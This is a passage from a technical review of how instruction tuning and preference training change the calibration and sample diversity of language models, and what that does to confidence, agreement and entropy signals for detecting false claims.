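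Some of the remaining error may come from incorrect labels. Fadeeva and colleagues' earlier tests used a weaker automatic fact-checker that agreed with human annotators on only 77% of claims, and CCP's AUROC was just 0.66 for Mistral 7B. On 100 claims from another model, Vicuna 13B, CCP scored 0.74 against the automatic labels and 0.78 against the human ones. The sample is small, but the lower score with automatic labels is consistent with label errors reducing the measured AUROC.

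AUROC averages over all pairs of claims, but someone who checks only the most suspicious claims cares mainly about the bottom of the ranking, where CCP does less well. Dentan and colleagues looked at the first fifth of the false claims that each method catches. Over that range, 69% of the claims CCP flagged were false on average, compared with 78% for their own method, which had a slightly lower AUROC overall. Instead of an NLI model, their method uses counts of which tokens appear next to each other in Wikipedia. It treats two tokens with similar neighbours, such as "699" and "499", as contradictory because they can usually replace each other in a sentence.

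CCP also works only for short passages. When Müller and colleagues applied it to entire long answers, nearly all the scores fell to about zero, whether the answer was right or wrong. This happens because the values for each word are multiplied together. Ten words with a CCP of 0.99 each give a score of 0.90, but a thousand give 0.00004.

The LM-Polygraph results show that token probabilities still carry some information about false claims after tuning. This part of the benchmark includes no base models, so we have to look at simpler tasks to see whether tuning weakened the signal.

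### GPT-4 and an early repair

The best-known before-and-after result is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives the model's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probability of the answer letter as the confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after reinforcement learning, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from less than one percentage point to about seven.

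A loss of ability probably doesn't explain this. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams, and the tuned model averaged 74.0%. Scores on individual exams did change. For example, the score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5% to 67.5%.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2022. They mainly studied base models, but in a quick experiment, a model tuned with RLHF looked very miscalibrated. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several unrelated tasks.

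A temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This could undo the effect of tuning. Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and tuning raises each to the power 2.5. After rescaling, the first option has a probability of 0.91. A temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly.

A preference for typical text would produce this kind of sharpening. In the formula from the previous section, the exponent is 1 + α/β, so an exponent of 2.5 would correspond to an α/β of 1.5. A single temperature can undo the sharpening if tuning sharpens every question by the same power. It can't fully correct a model whose reward favoured some kinds of answer over others, or sharpened its distribution more on some questions than on others. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement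 learning might do damage that a temperature can't undo.

Later work suggests that one temperature is often not enough. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), GPT-4's probabilities remained less well calibrated than its stated confidence even after temperature scaling. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues argue that the shift caused by RLHF varies, so they predict a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10–50% or more over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

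We can't check how the newest commercial models' calibration compares with GPT-4's, because developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures for any of them.

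### Probability piling onto one option

Müller and colleagues extended the GPT-4 test to as many as 20 open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. The models were base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions, mostly from the same families. Each answered about 25,000 multiple-choice questions from four datasets: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), a multiple-choice version of GSM8K and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt contained three worked examples and asked for a single letter. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to 1 and used the highest as the model's confidence.

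In most families, the instruction-tuned models had a higher ECE than the base models. The plots also showed that many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, which the ECE alone does not show. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence. An overconfident model's scores are too high but may still vary from question to question, whereas a polarized model's scores are nearly all the same. The instruction-tuned Mistral models were the main exception.

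The reasoning models differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral were as polarized as the instruction-tuned models. Qwen3 and two DeepSeek-R1 models kept their probability more spread out and were calibrated about as well as base models or better. Müller and colleagues link this difference to how the models reason. The gpt-oss models and Magistral settled on one option early, while Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models went through several options and expressed doubt about them, so their reasoning was much longer.

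High confidence after reasoning is not surprising. The final letter depends on the text before it, and the model's overall probability for an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(answer | question) = average of P(answer | question, reasoning)

If a model's reasoning ends with "so it must be C", the next token will be C with a probability near 1, even if the conclusion is doubtful. Most of the uncertainty is then in which reasoning the model happened to write, and the probability of the answer letter doesn't measure that. This probability remains informative only if the reasoning leaves the question partly open, as it seems to have done in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

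The comparison between providers warrants caution. It includes only four families of reasoning models, and gpt-oss has no base version in the test. Magistral's reasoning often failed to end, so the researchers cut it off after 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling the model to answer, which may partly explain its polarization. The two DeepSeek models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the output of its larger R1 model. Imitation uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so their better calibration would fit the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, but the experiment wasn't set up to test this. Müller and colleagues describe their own explanation, differences in training, as a hypothesis.

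With the prompt used for the final results, base models put an average of only 24% of their probability on the four answer letters, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models. The rest went to tokens that were not valid answers. Rescaling makes the four letters' probabilities add up to 1 in both cases, but a base model's confidence then describes only a small part of what it might have written. Rescaling made calibration much better in one of the Mistral base models, so some of the base models' good calibration depends on this step.

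### How a collapsed score can have a low ECE

If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1, its ECE equals its error rate. The ECE will be 0.05 on an easy test where the model gets 95% right and 0.50 on a hard test where it gets half right, although the scores are equally useless on both. This may partly explain why Müller and colleagues found higher ECEs on GPQA and the GSM8K questions than on MMLU, since harder questions can raise a polarized model's ECE without any change in its confidence.

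For the same reason, a useless score can beat a useful one. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 950 right.

| Model | Confidence | Questions | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarized | 1.00 | 1,000 | 950 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Spread out | 0.90 | 800 | 792 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| | 0.60 | 200 | 158 | | |

The second model is underconfident in both groups, so its ECE is more than twice as high. But checking only its 200 low-confidence answers would catch 42 of its 50 errors, whereas the polarized model's confidence scores don't help locate its errors. *Just Ask for Calibration* therefore reports a ranking measure alongside ECE, and Müller and colleagues pair ECE with plots of the scores.

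### Does the order survive?

A polarized model's confidence scores can look identical on a plot and still differ. A language model computes a raw score (a logit) for each option, and the probabilities depend on the gaps between these logits. With two options, a gap of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995 and a gap of 15 gives 0.9999997. Both round to 1.00, but a temperature of 2.5 would turn them into 0.982 and 0.998. Müller and colleagues conclude that a polarized model has lost any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that recalibration can't restore it. This is true if the confidence scores are exactly tied, but may not hold if they only look tied.

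The question is whether a larger gap still goes with a better chance of being right. Müller and colleagues argue that once the gaps become this large, the differences between them are mostly noise, but they don't test this directly. They calculated AUROC but didn't use it as a criterion because their subject was calibration.

The most direct evidence that tuning preserves the ranking of answers by confidence comes from Llama 2, an open model family that Meta released in 2023 in base and RLHF versions. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made the 70-billion-parameter model clearly more confident and its sampled answers less varied. They also measured how well three scores separated right answers from wrong ones in base and RLHF models.

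The first score is the negative log-likelihood of one answer, the sum of −log p over its tokens. The second, predictive entropy, averages this value over several sampled answers. The third, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning before computing entropy. The table gives the AUROC for the base model, then for the RLHF model.

| Dataset | One answer's log-likelihood | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
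|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.85 |
| SciQA (science) | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.73 → 0.74 |
| CoQA (questions about a given text) | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.43 |

The two scores based on several samples changed little on average after RLHF, from 0.66 and 0.68 to 0.69 for both. They fell considerably on CoQA but rose on TriviaQA and StrategyQA. The score based on a single answer improved on all five datasets, and its average rose from 0.55 to 0.67.

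The results show that a model can become more confident without its scores getting worse at ranking answers, but not that RLHF generally improves token probabilities. The sum of −log p grows with the length of an answer, and a base model may keep generating text after answering, which would add noise to its score. RLHF would then improve the ranking just by making the answers more uniform. The two models also gave different answers and made different mistakes, so their scores were not tested under the same conditions.

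Ranking the RLHF model's answers by semantic entropy helped filter out wrong ones. The model got 84.4% of TriviaQA answers right. When Tomani and colleagues dropped the quarter of answers with the highest semantic entropy, accuracy on the rest rose to 92.6%.

These findings don't strictly contradict those of Müller and colleagues. Tomani and colleagues scored short written answers, in which the model's uncertainty can affect the probabilities of several tokens, whereas Müller and colleagues scored a single letter. Llama 2 is also an old model, and newer ones often go through more stages of tuning, as Olmo 3 did. Comparing ranking before and after tuning in current models would be more informative than either experiment.

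### What this implies for claims in a long answer

None of these before-and-after results covers claims taken from a long text. If sharpening acted on such claims as it does in the simple formula, raising the probabilities in the birth-year example to the power 2.5 would increase Madonna's CCP from 0.90 to 0.996 and the painter's from 0.41 to 0.57.

The painter's birth year still looks more doubtful than Madonna's, but a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag it. In other cases, sharpening can change which claim looks more doubtful, as it can with whole answers.

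Reading a tuned model's token probabilities as the chance that a claim is true is unsafe. They are probably still useful for ranking claims, since CCP ranked claims better than chance in all five of the LM-Polygraph tests on tuned models. Any threshold for flagging false claims has to be set using labelled claims written by the same tuned model, because one chosen for its base version will probably miss too many false claims.

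## Loss of variety between samples and what it does to agreement scores

Sharpening harms sampling agreement more than it harms token probabilities. Suppose tuning raises the probability of one question's answer from 0.9 to 0.999 and another's from 0.7 to 0.93. The token probabilities still show which is higher, but ten samples per question will often be unanimous for both, giving them the same agreement score. How much this matters depends on how often a tuned model's samples all agree and how often the answer they agree on is false.

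### Ten samples before and after sharpening

Suppose a base model gives the right birth year for Madonna with probability 0.9 and a wrong birth year for a little-known painter with probability 0.7, and in each case one other year has the remaining probability. If ten samples are independent, they all give the more likely year with probability 0.9¹⁰ for Madonna and 0.7¹⁰ for the painter. Now suppose tuning cubes the probabilities and rescales them, as in the earlier example of raters who like typical text.

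| | Madonna's year (true) | Painter's year (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before tuning | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Chance that ten samples all agree | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Probability after tuning | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| Chance that ten samples all agree | 0.99 | 0.47 |

Before tuning, the true and false years both get a perfect agreement score about 1% of the time. After tuning, they tie this way 46% of the time. With ties counted as half, the chance that agreement ranks the true year higher falls from 0.87 to 0.76.

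The order of the underlying probabilities hasn't changed, so more samples would help. With 50 samples, both years would get a perfect score only 2% of the time. But more samples help only if the sharpening is moderate. With a power of 6 instead of 3, all 50 samples would give the painter's wrong year 73% of the time.

Semantic entropy has the same weakness. If all the samples fall into one cluster, that cluster's share is 1 and the entropy is 0, whether the answer is right or wrong. Among questions with a single cluster, every score is therefore tied and AUROC is 0.5 by definition. A better clustering method can't change this if the samples really all mean the same thing.

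The single-cluster rate, the share of questions whose samples all fall in one cluster, doesn't by itself show how much the loss of variety damages agreement scores. Suppose a model's samples agree unanimously on 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, agreement is 0.6 and the model gets 24 right. The damage then depends on how often the 60 unanimous answers are right.

| Unanimous answers that are right | ECE | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, unanimous questions only |
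|---|---|---|---|
| 57 of 60 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 36 of 60 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the top row, agreement is well calibrated and fairly good at ranking, although it doesn't distinguish the three wrong unanimous answers from the correct ones. In the bottom row, agreement is useless even though the single-cluster rate is the same. So we need to know how much tuning reduces variety and whether it does so mainly where the model is right.

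### Where in training the variety goes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues had shown by 2024 that RLHF makes a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Later experiments measured the size of the effect and identified the stage at which it occurs.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured it at the level of tokens. Their branching factor is

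B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the model's whole answer and N is the number of tokens. If B is 4, the model is on average as undecided at each step as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. They drew 50 samples per prompt from base and tuned models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The tuned models' branching factor was typically two to five times lower, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

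These differences compound, because the effective number of different answers is B to the power N. A branching factor of 3 gives about 3.5 billion possible answers of 20 tokens, while 1.2 gives 38. But with 100 tokens, even 1.2 gives about 83 million. A tuned model may therefore repeat itself almost exactly in short answers and still write a different biography every time. (This calculation overstates the variety of long answers somewhat, because Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor often falls as an answer gets longer, in base models too.)

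A model with a low branching factor may still be uncertain about facts. If its answers always open with "Madonna is an American singer", those tokens have almost no entropy, but the number of Grammys it gives may still vary between samples. Yang and colleagues also found that giving a base model a short opening in the style of a tuned model lowered its branching factor. They suggest that tuning mostly steers the model towards predictable continuations that the base model could already produce.

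In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the Olmo 3 checkpoints to find out which stage removes the variety. They drew 16 samples per prompt from 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, on 15 tasks that included summarization, mathematics, coding and stories. They removed any reasoning that came before the final answer, converted each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and measured the average distance between embeddings. The table shows how much of the base model's distance remained after each stage.

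| After stage | Think, all tasks | Instruct, all tasks | Think, TruthfulQA | Instruct, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38% | 62% | 34% | 93% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% | 21% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 21% | 33% |

The two lines end up with about equally little variety, but Think loses most of it in SFT, while Instruct loses a large part in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the training data. Think's SFT examples were about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two teacher models, so imitating them closely meant imitating a narrow range of answers, which left little variety for DPO to remove.

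Instruct's SFT drew on more sources. It also started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model, so it recovered some variety that the earlier training had removed. This makes the comparison less clean than one between two independently trained models. But the result for Think shows that SFT on a narrow set of examples can remove a lot of variety.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove much variety either. The RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty, so a fully optimized model would put all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. The RL-Zero models evidently stopped far short of that. They were also much less accurate than Think, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K compared with Think's 93%.

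Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the Think models' loss of variety is in their weights, not in the format of the answer. When they suppressed the models' written reasoning, accuracy fell, often sharply, but the final answers remained about as uniform as before, so writing out the reasoning does not explain the low variety.

### When a loss of variety is harmless

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model got 56% of problems right on a single attempt, and taking the most common of its 16 answers raised its accuracy by 24 percentage points. The Think model got 93% right on a single attempt, and doing the same added only 0.4 points. Its samples agree more because they are more often right, so their high agreement is justified.

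Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers by repeating their measurement on correct answers alone. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, so the correct solutions had also become more alike. This matters to someone who wants several different solutions, but it doesn't harm an agreement score based on the final number, because correct solutions give the same number however they reach it.

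TruthfulQA gave the opposite result. For every model, the most common answer was right less often than the greedy answer, which the model writes by taking the most likely token at each step. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's design. Its questions invite common misconceptions and the samples converge on them, so higher agreement means that more samples repeat the same mistake.

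Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can have both effects in the same model. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and drew 256 answers per question before and after training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 78 test questions had 65 to 128 right answers before training, and 83% of them had more than 128 afterward. Of the questions that started with one to four right answers, 61% stayed in that range and 17% fell to zero.

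This happens because the reward teaches the model from the difference between right and wrong answers to the same question. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, for example eight. If all eight are wrong, the question contributes nothing to the update, so easier questions determine how the model changes. Kim and colleagues found that the entropy of the samples fell consistently across levels of difficulty. On the hardest questions, then, the answers seem to become more alike without becoming more accurate, which would make their agreement misleading.

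### Counting the questions on which every sample agrees

Distances between embeddings show that answers have become more alike, but an agreement score depends on whether the answers fall into different clusters. In the single-author preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counted the clusters directly. Liu drew ten samples at temperature 1 for each of the first 200 questions in TruthfulQA, limited answers to 40 tokens and put two answers in the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. The table gives the single-cluster rate, with the average number of clusters per question in brackets.

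| Model line | Base | After SFT | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% (9.26) | not released | 28.5% (3.58) |
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | 0.0% (9.28) | 1.5% (8.63) | 4.0% (8.01) |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tulu 3 | 0.0% (9.46) | 0.0% (9.02) | 0.5% (9.31) |

Tuning greatly reduced the variety of Qwen3-14B's samples. It left more than a quarter of the questions with only one cluster, and on those questions no agreement score can separate right answers from wrong ones. The rate was much lower in two other tuned models, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B Instruct. Knowing that a model was tuned therefore does little to predict how often its samples will all agree.

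Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, mainly because of the Zephyr line, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. With 200 questions, 1.5% is three questions and 4.0% is eight. The average number of clusters fell by nearly the same amount in SFT as in DPO. In the Tulu 3 line, it fell during SFT and rose slightly in the last step, which combined DPO with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Qwen3-14B showed the largest effect but had no SFT checkpoint to test.

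The Olmo 3 results also suggest that no single training stage is always responsible for the loss of variety. On TruthfulQA, the Instruct line lost most of its variety in DPO, while the Think line lost most of its variety in SFT. The training data and settings at each stage seem to matter more than the method used.

### How far the count depends on the method

The single-cluster rate depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. Liu also clustered the Qwen3-14B samples with NLI models, grouping two answers only if each implied the other. This lowered the rate from 28.5% to between 6% and 9%. On all 790 of Liu's questions, the rate was 40% measured by shared character pairs and 79% measured by embeddings.

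The contrast is even greater for Mistral 7B Instruct. Its rate was 1.0% when measured by character pairs on 200 questions. On 50 of those questions, it was 78% with one embedding model and 92% with another. Liu argues that character pairs understate the problem because a model can vary its wording without changing its meaning. This is plausible, since Karouzos and colleagues found that tuned models often used more varied vocabulary while their answers became closer in meaning. But embeddings can also place two answers close together because they are about the same topic, even if they disagree on a fact.

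The single-cluster rate also depends on the limit on answer length. In a separate test on 50 questions, the tuned Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 32% with a 40-token limit to 10% with 100 tokens and 8% with 200. Part of this drop comes from the measure, because longer texts share fewer of their character pairs just by containing more words. The rest presumably comes from extra content that varies between samples.

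With five samples on 50 questions, raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the rate only from 62% to 38%. If the leading answer has nearly all the probability, raising the temperature slightly leaves most samples the same.

Liu recommends against relying on samples if they form a single cluster for more than 5% of questions. Measuring this rate is a useful check because it needs no labelled answers. But the 5% threshold is hard to justify, because changing the clustering method can move the same model across it. And as the example with 60 unanimous answers shows, a high rate does little harm if those answers are nearly always right.

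### What token entropy adds when the samples agree

Token entropy can still vary where all ten samples agree. Liu found that the average token entropy of greedy answers in the Zephyr line fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. The final model kept 66% of the base model's token entropy, and Liu concludes that tuning suppresses variety between samples much more than uncertainty about tokens.

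These figures don't show that, because the final Zephyr model still had 8.01 clusters per question, 86% of the base model's 9.28. By this comparison, it lost more token entropy than variety between answers. The comparison doesn't prove the reverse either, since entropy and cluster counts are on different scales and ten samples can't form more than ten clusters. The ten-sample example is a better argument for token entropy, which can distinguish 0.999 from 0.93 even if all the samples agree.

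Liu also tested how well token entropy and semantic entropy separate right from wrong answers on the 790 questions, this time clustering by character pairs.

| Questions | Token entropy, AUROC | Semantic entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All samples in one cluster (40%) | 0.603 | 0.500 |
| More than one cluster (60%) | 0.587 | 0.572 |
| All questions | 0.599 | 0.548 |

The 0.500 in the first row follows from the definition, not from an experiment. The 0.603 beside it is an experimental result, but a modest one, since a wrong answer still has lower token entropy than a right one in about 40% of pairs. Token entropy was also not clearly better than every sample-based method. A version of SelfCheckGPT that compared embeddings of five samples with the greedy answer had an AUROC of 0.588, not significantly different from token entropy's 0.599.

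In the paper's other experiments, the overall AUROC of token entropy on TruthfulQA was as low as 0.49, which is close to chance. Part of the problem may be the labels. Liu used Llama 3.2 3B to judge the answers, and in a check on 175 clear cases, its labels matched the dataset's reference answers only 77% of the time.

The table also suggests that collapse is not the main reason semantic entropy did badly. Even where the samples differed, its AUROC was only 0.572. We can estimate what the overall figure would be if right and wrong answers were equally likely to have a single cluster. There are then three kinds of pair that contribute:

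0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.572 ≈ 0.53

The first term covers pairs in which both answers have a single cluster, so they tie. The second covers pairs in which only the right answer has a single cluster, so it wins. The third covers pairs in which neither does. Pairs in which only the wrong answer has a single cluster contribute nothing. The measured figure was 0.548, so right answers were probably only a little more likely than wrong ones to be unanimous. This resembles the bottom row of the earlier example, where unanimity is unrelated to truth.

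The result was different for mathematics. On 500 GSM8K problems, the highest token entropy in an answer had an AUROC of 0.724, but answer length alone reached 0.849, and adding entropy raised that by only 0.002. Wrong solutions tended to be longer, so token entropy may partly have been measuring the problem's difficulty.

### Why agreement stayed calibrated on science questions

Müller and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about agreement in tuned models. Their experiment on science and mathematics questions, described earlier, compared agreement on the final answer with stated confidence, P(True) and CCP, using the same 685,000 responses from 12 models. Only agreement was well calibrated. Final answers varied more on harder datasets such as GPQA and SciBench, as they should.

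If unanimous answers have a confidence of 1 and agreement is well calibrated, then nearly all unanimous answers must be right. That puts these results close to the top row of the earlier example. Müller and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with a high single-cluster rate, and it doesn't contradict Liu's 0.500, which describes only the unanimous questions. Agreement can estimate accuracy well across a whole test without helping to find the few errors on which every sample agrees.

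The choice of questions probably explains most of the remaining difference. Calculation slips can change from one sample to the next, so the wrong final answers tend to vary. But a model can repeat a misconception learned from its training text in every sample, and TruthfulQA was built to elicit such misconceptions. Müller and colleagues note that agreement fails when samples share an error, though they found no sign that this was a systematic problem on their datasets.

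The Olmo 3 results support this explanation because the same models answered both kinds of question. Voting among samples gave the base model a large gain on GSM8K but hurt it on TruthfulQA. Model family is a less likely explanation, since Liu's study and the one by Müller and colleagues both included Qwen3 models, though of different sizes.

The scoring may also have made agreement look better in Müller and colleagues' experiment. Because the models judged each multiple-choice option separately, three of every four judgements were about a wrong option. A model can reject an obviously wrong option in all ten samples without being able to identify the right one, and each rejection counts as confident and correct. This can't explain the results on the three arithmetic datasets, where the models had to produce a number.

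Responses in this experiment averaged 2,403 tokens on GPQA, but a follow-up prompt reduced each response, however long, to its final verdict or number. The wording and reasoning could differ between samples. Every sample had to give a final answer, though, so two samples could disagree but could not simply discuss different things. A biography has no such answer, so the experiment shows that agreement can work after long reasoning but does not show whether it works for each claim in a long text.

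### Omission and contradiction in long answers

A new sample of a biography can support a claim, contradict it or leave out its topic. A contradiction is direct evidence that the model is unsure, but an omission may only mean that the sample covered other topics.

Two questions from Liu's paper illustrate the difference. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the model said in all ten samples that they pass through the body harmlessly, though the wording varied. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, it gave conflicting answers, sometimes "The British are coming!" and sometimes "The Regulars are coming out".

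Clustering by mutual implication can separate answers that agree. If one answer about watermelon seeds adds a detail about digestion, it implies the shorter answer, but the shorter answer doesn't imply it, so the two go into different clusters. In a check on 30 questions whose samples all had similar embeddings, Liu found an average mutual implication rate of only 19%, compared with 9% on 20 questions with several clusters. Liu attributes the low rate to answers that share a core but differ in supporting details. Semantic entropy for whole long answers can therefore be high even when the model isn't uncertain about any single fact.

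Splitting the text into claims solves part of this problem, but one still has to decide how to count samples that don't mention a claim. The made-up counts below compare the true claim that Madonna studied dance at university with the false claim that she has won 20 Grammys, using ten new biographies before and after tuning.

| Claim | Support | Contradict | Silent | Support among all ten | Support among those that mention it |
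|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance studies, before | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 Grammys, before | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Dance studies, after | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 Grammys, after | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Before tuning, the two claims tie if samples that don't mention a claim count against it, because the score doesn't distinguish a minor fact from a doubtful one. Leaving those samples out separates the claims clearly. After tuning, the model gives the same wrong number every time it mentions the Grammys. Both claims then score 1.0 if the samples that don't mention them are left out, and the false claim scores well above the true one if they are counted.

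The ten tuned biographies in this example could each include different albums, films and family details without any of them contradicting the false claim. The single-cluster rate for whole answers would then be 0%, so the fall in Liu's rate with longer answers is not evidence that agreement regains its ability to detect false claims in long text.

Counting silence against a claim could still help to rank claims, even without any contradictions, because models may leave out obscure facts more often than famous ones and probably make more mistakes about the obscure ones. But the score would mainly measure how often biographies mention a fact, and a widespread error about a famous person would still score highly.

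Karouzos and colleagues came closest to measuring contradiction by stage of training. They used an NLI model to compare pairs of samples and computed

diversity = 1 − average of [P(implies) − P(contradicts)]

A value near 0 means the samples imply one another, a value near 1 means they are neutral on average, and a value above 1 means contradiction outweighs implication. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, the final Think model's value stayed above 1 while Instruct's fell below it. So the Think answers still conflicted with one another, even though their embeddings had moved much closer together. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't determine whether the conflict reflected a range of views or incoherence.

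This average has two limitations for claims in long text. If the sentences imply each other in half the pairs and contradict each other in the other half, the average is 1, the same as if every pair discussed unrelated facts. The method also compares only sentences that are in the same position in each answer, so two biographies with the same facts in a different order can look neutral. It can also miss a contradiction about the Grammys if one biography mentions them in its second sentence and the other in its fifth.

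These experiments show that tuning can make samples agree on false short answers, but they don't measure how often it removes the contradictions that would expose a false claim in a biography. A direct test, which none of them includes, would count the supporting, contradicting and silent samples for each claim before and after every stage of tuning, and compare the counts for true and false claims.

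## Asking the model: stated confidence and true-or-false judgements after tuning

Tuning sharpens the model's distribution over answers, which determines both token probabilities and sampling agreement. Judging whether a claim is true is a separate task, and a model trained to follow instructions should be better at it. Tuning can therefore improve stated confidence and P(True) while damaging the other two signals. But preference tuning also affects the confidence the model states, and may inflate it if raters prefer answers that sound sure.

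### What a base model does with the question

A base model continues text. If a prompt asks how confident it is, from 0 to 10, that Madonna has won 20 Grammys, it may write a number, another question or a forum user's reply. Any number it writes is only a guess at what would come next in such a document. SFT teaches the model to answer the request.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a short answer and a probability. The base versions of Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Mistral gave usable replies to only 12%, 16% and 37% of the questions, while the tuned versions did so for about 90% or more on every dataset. The two Qwen base models gave usable replies to 93% and 97%, perhaps because their pretraining data contained instructions, as Olmo 3's did. Worked examples in the prompt can also help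 base models give usable replies, so an unusable reply doesn't show that a base model has no information about whether the claim is true.

In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of base and tuned versions of the same models: Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model with 46.7 billion parameters. They took facts from T-REx, a dataset of relations between things named in Wikipedia. They made a false version of each fact by swapping in an object from another fact of the same kind, for example changing Victor Hugo's birthplace from France to China. The test set had 13,600 statements, half of them true.

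They scored each statement in four ways:

- stated confidence
- the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the statement is true, which is P(True) with a different word
- sequence probability, the average log-probability of the statement's own tokens
- a trained probe, a small network that predicts truth from the model's internal activations, after training on 54,000 labelled statements

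They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, depends only on the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.5 here.

Both ways of asking worked better in the tuned version of every pair. Sequence probability beat them only in the base models. Its performance varied fairly little from model to model, so the ranking reversed after tuning mainly because asking improved.

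The probe did best, beating sequence probability by 0.3 on average. Only stated confidence in the tuned Mistral 7B came close, and every other score was at least 0.1 lower. The probe needs labelled data and access to the model's internals, so it is more useful as an upper reference than as a practical alternative. It also worked well in base models, which suggests that they already represented something about whether a statement was true and that tuning mostly taught them to report it.

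The test shows less about a model's own mistakes, which are usually more plausible than the claim that a French novelist was born in China. Kim and Kang measured how much plausibility matters by having tuned models rate answers. The average stated confidence was 0.18 for an answer taken from a different question, 0.76 for another model's wrong answer to the same question, and 0.82 for the correct answer.

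These averages cover different sets of questions, but when answers to the same question were compared directly, the correct one still scored only 0.056 higher than the plausible wrong one. It scored higher in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%, which comes to 0.55 if a tie counts as half. The questions were hard, and the models themselves answered only 24% correctly. When Kim and Kang ranked each model's own answers across all the questions in a dataset, the average AUROC was 0.70. Stated confidence may therefore be better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at choosing between two plausible answers to one question. The claims in a biography concern different facts, so 0.70 is probably the more relevant figure.

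### How a reward can favour confident wording

The preference data used to train a reward model rarely include stated confidences, so the model has little chance to learn that high confidence should go with a good answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They took preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two copies of each, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3.

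The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether raters had preferred or rejected the answer. A model trained with DPO, which can be used as a reward model, had the same bias.

The formula for the optimum of preference tuning shows what this bias could do. Suppose an SFT model asked about a true claim is twice as likely to write 10 as 7, and for a false claim it is twice as likely to write 7. If it always writes its most likely number, it separates the two claims. Now suppose the reward is 0.2 higher for a 10 than for a 7, and β is 0.1. The odds of a 10 are then multiplied by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, for both claims:

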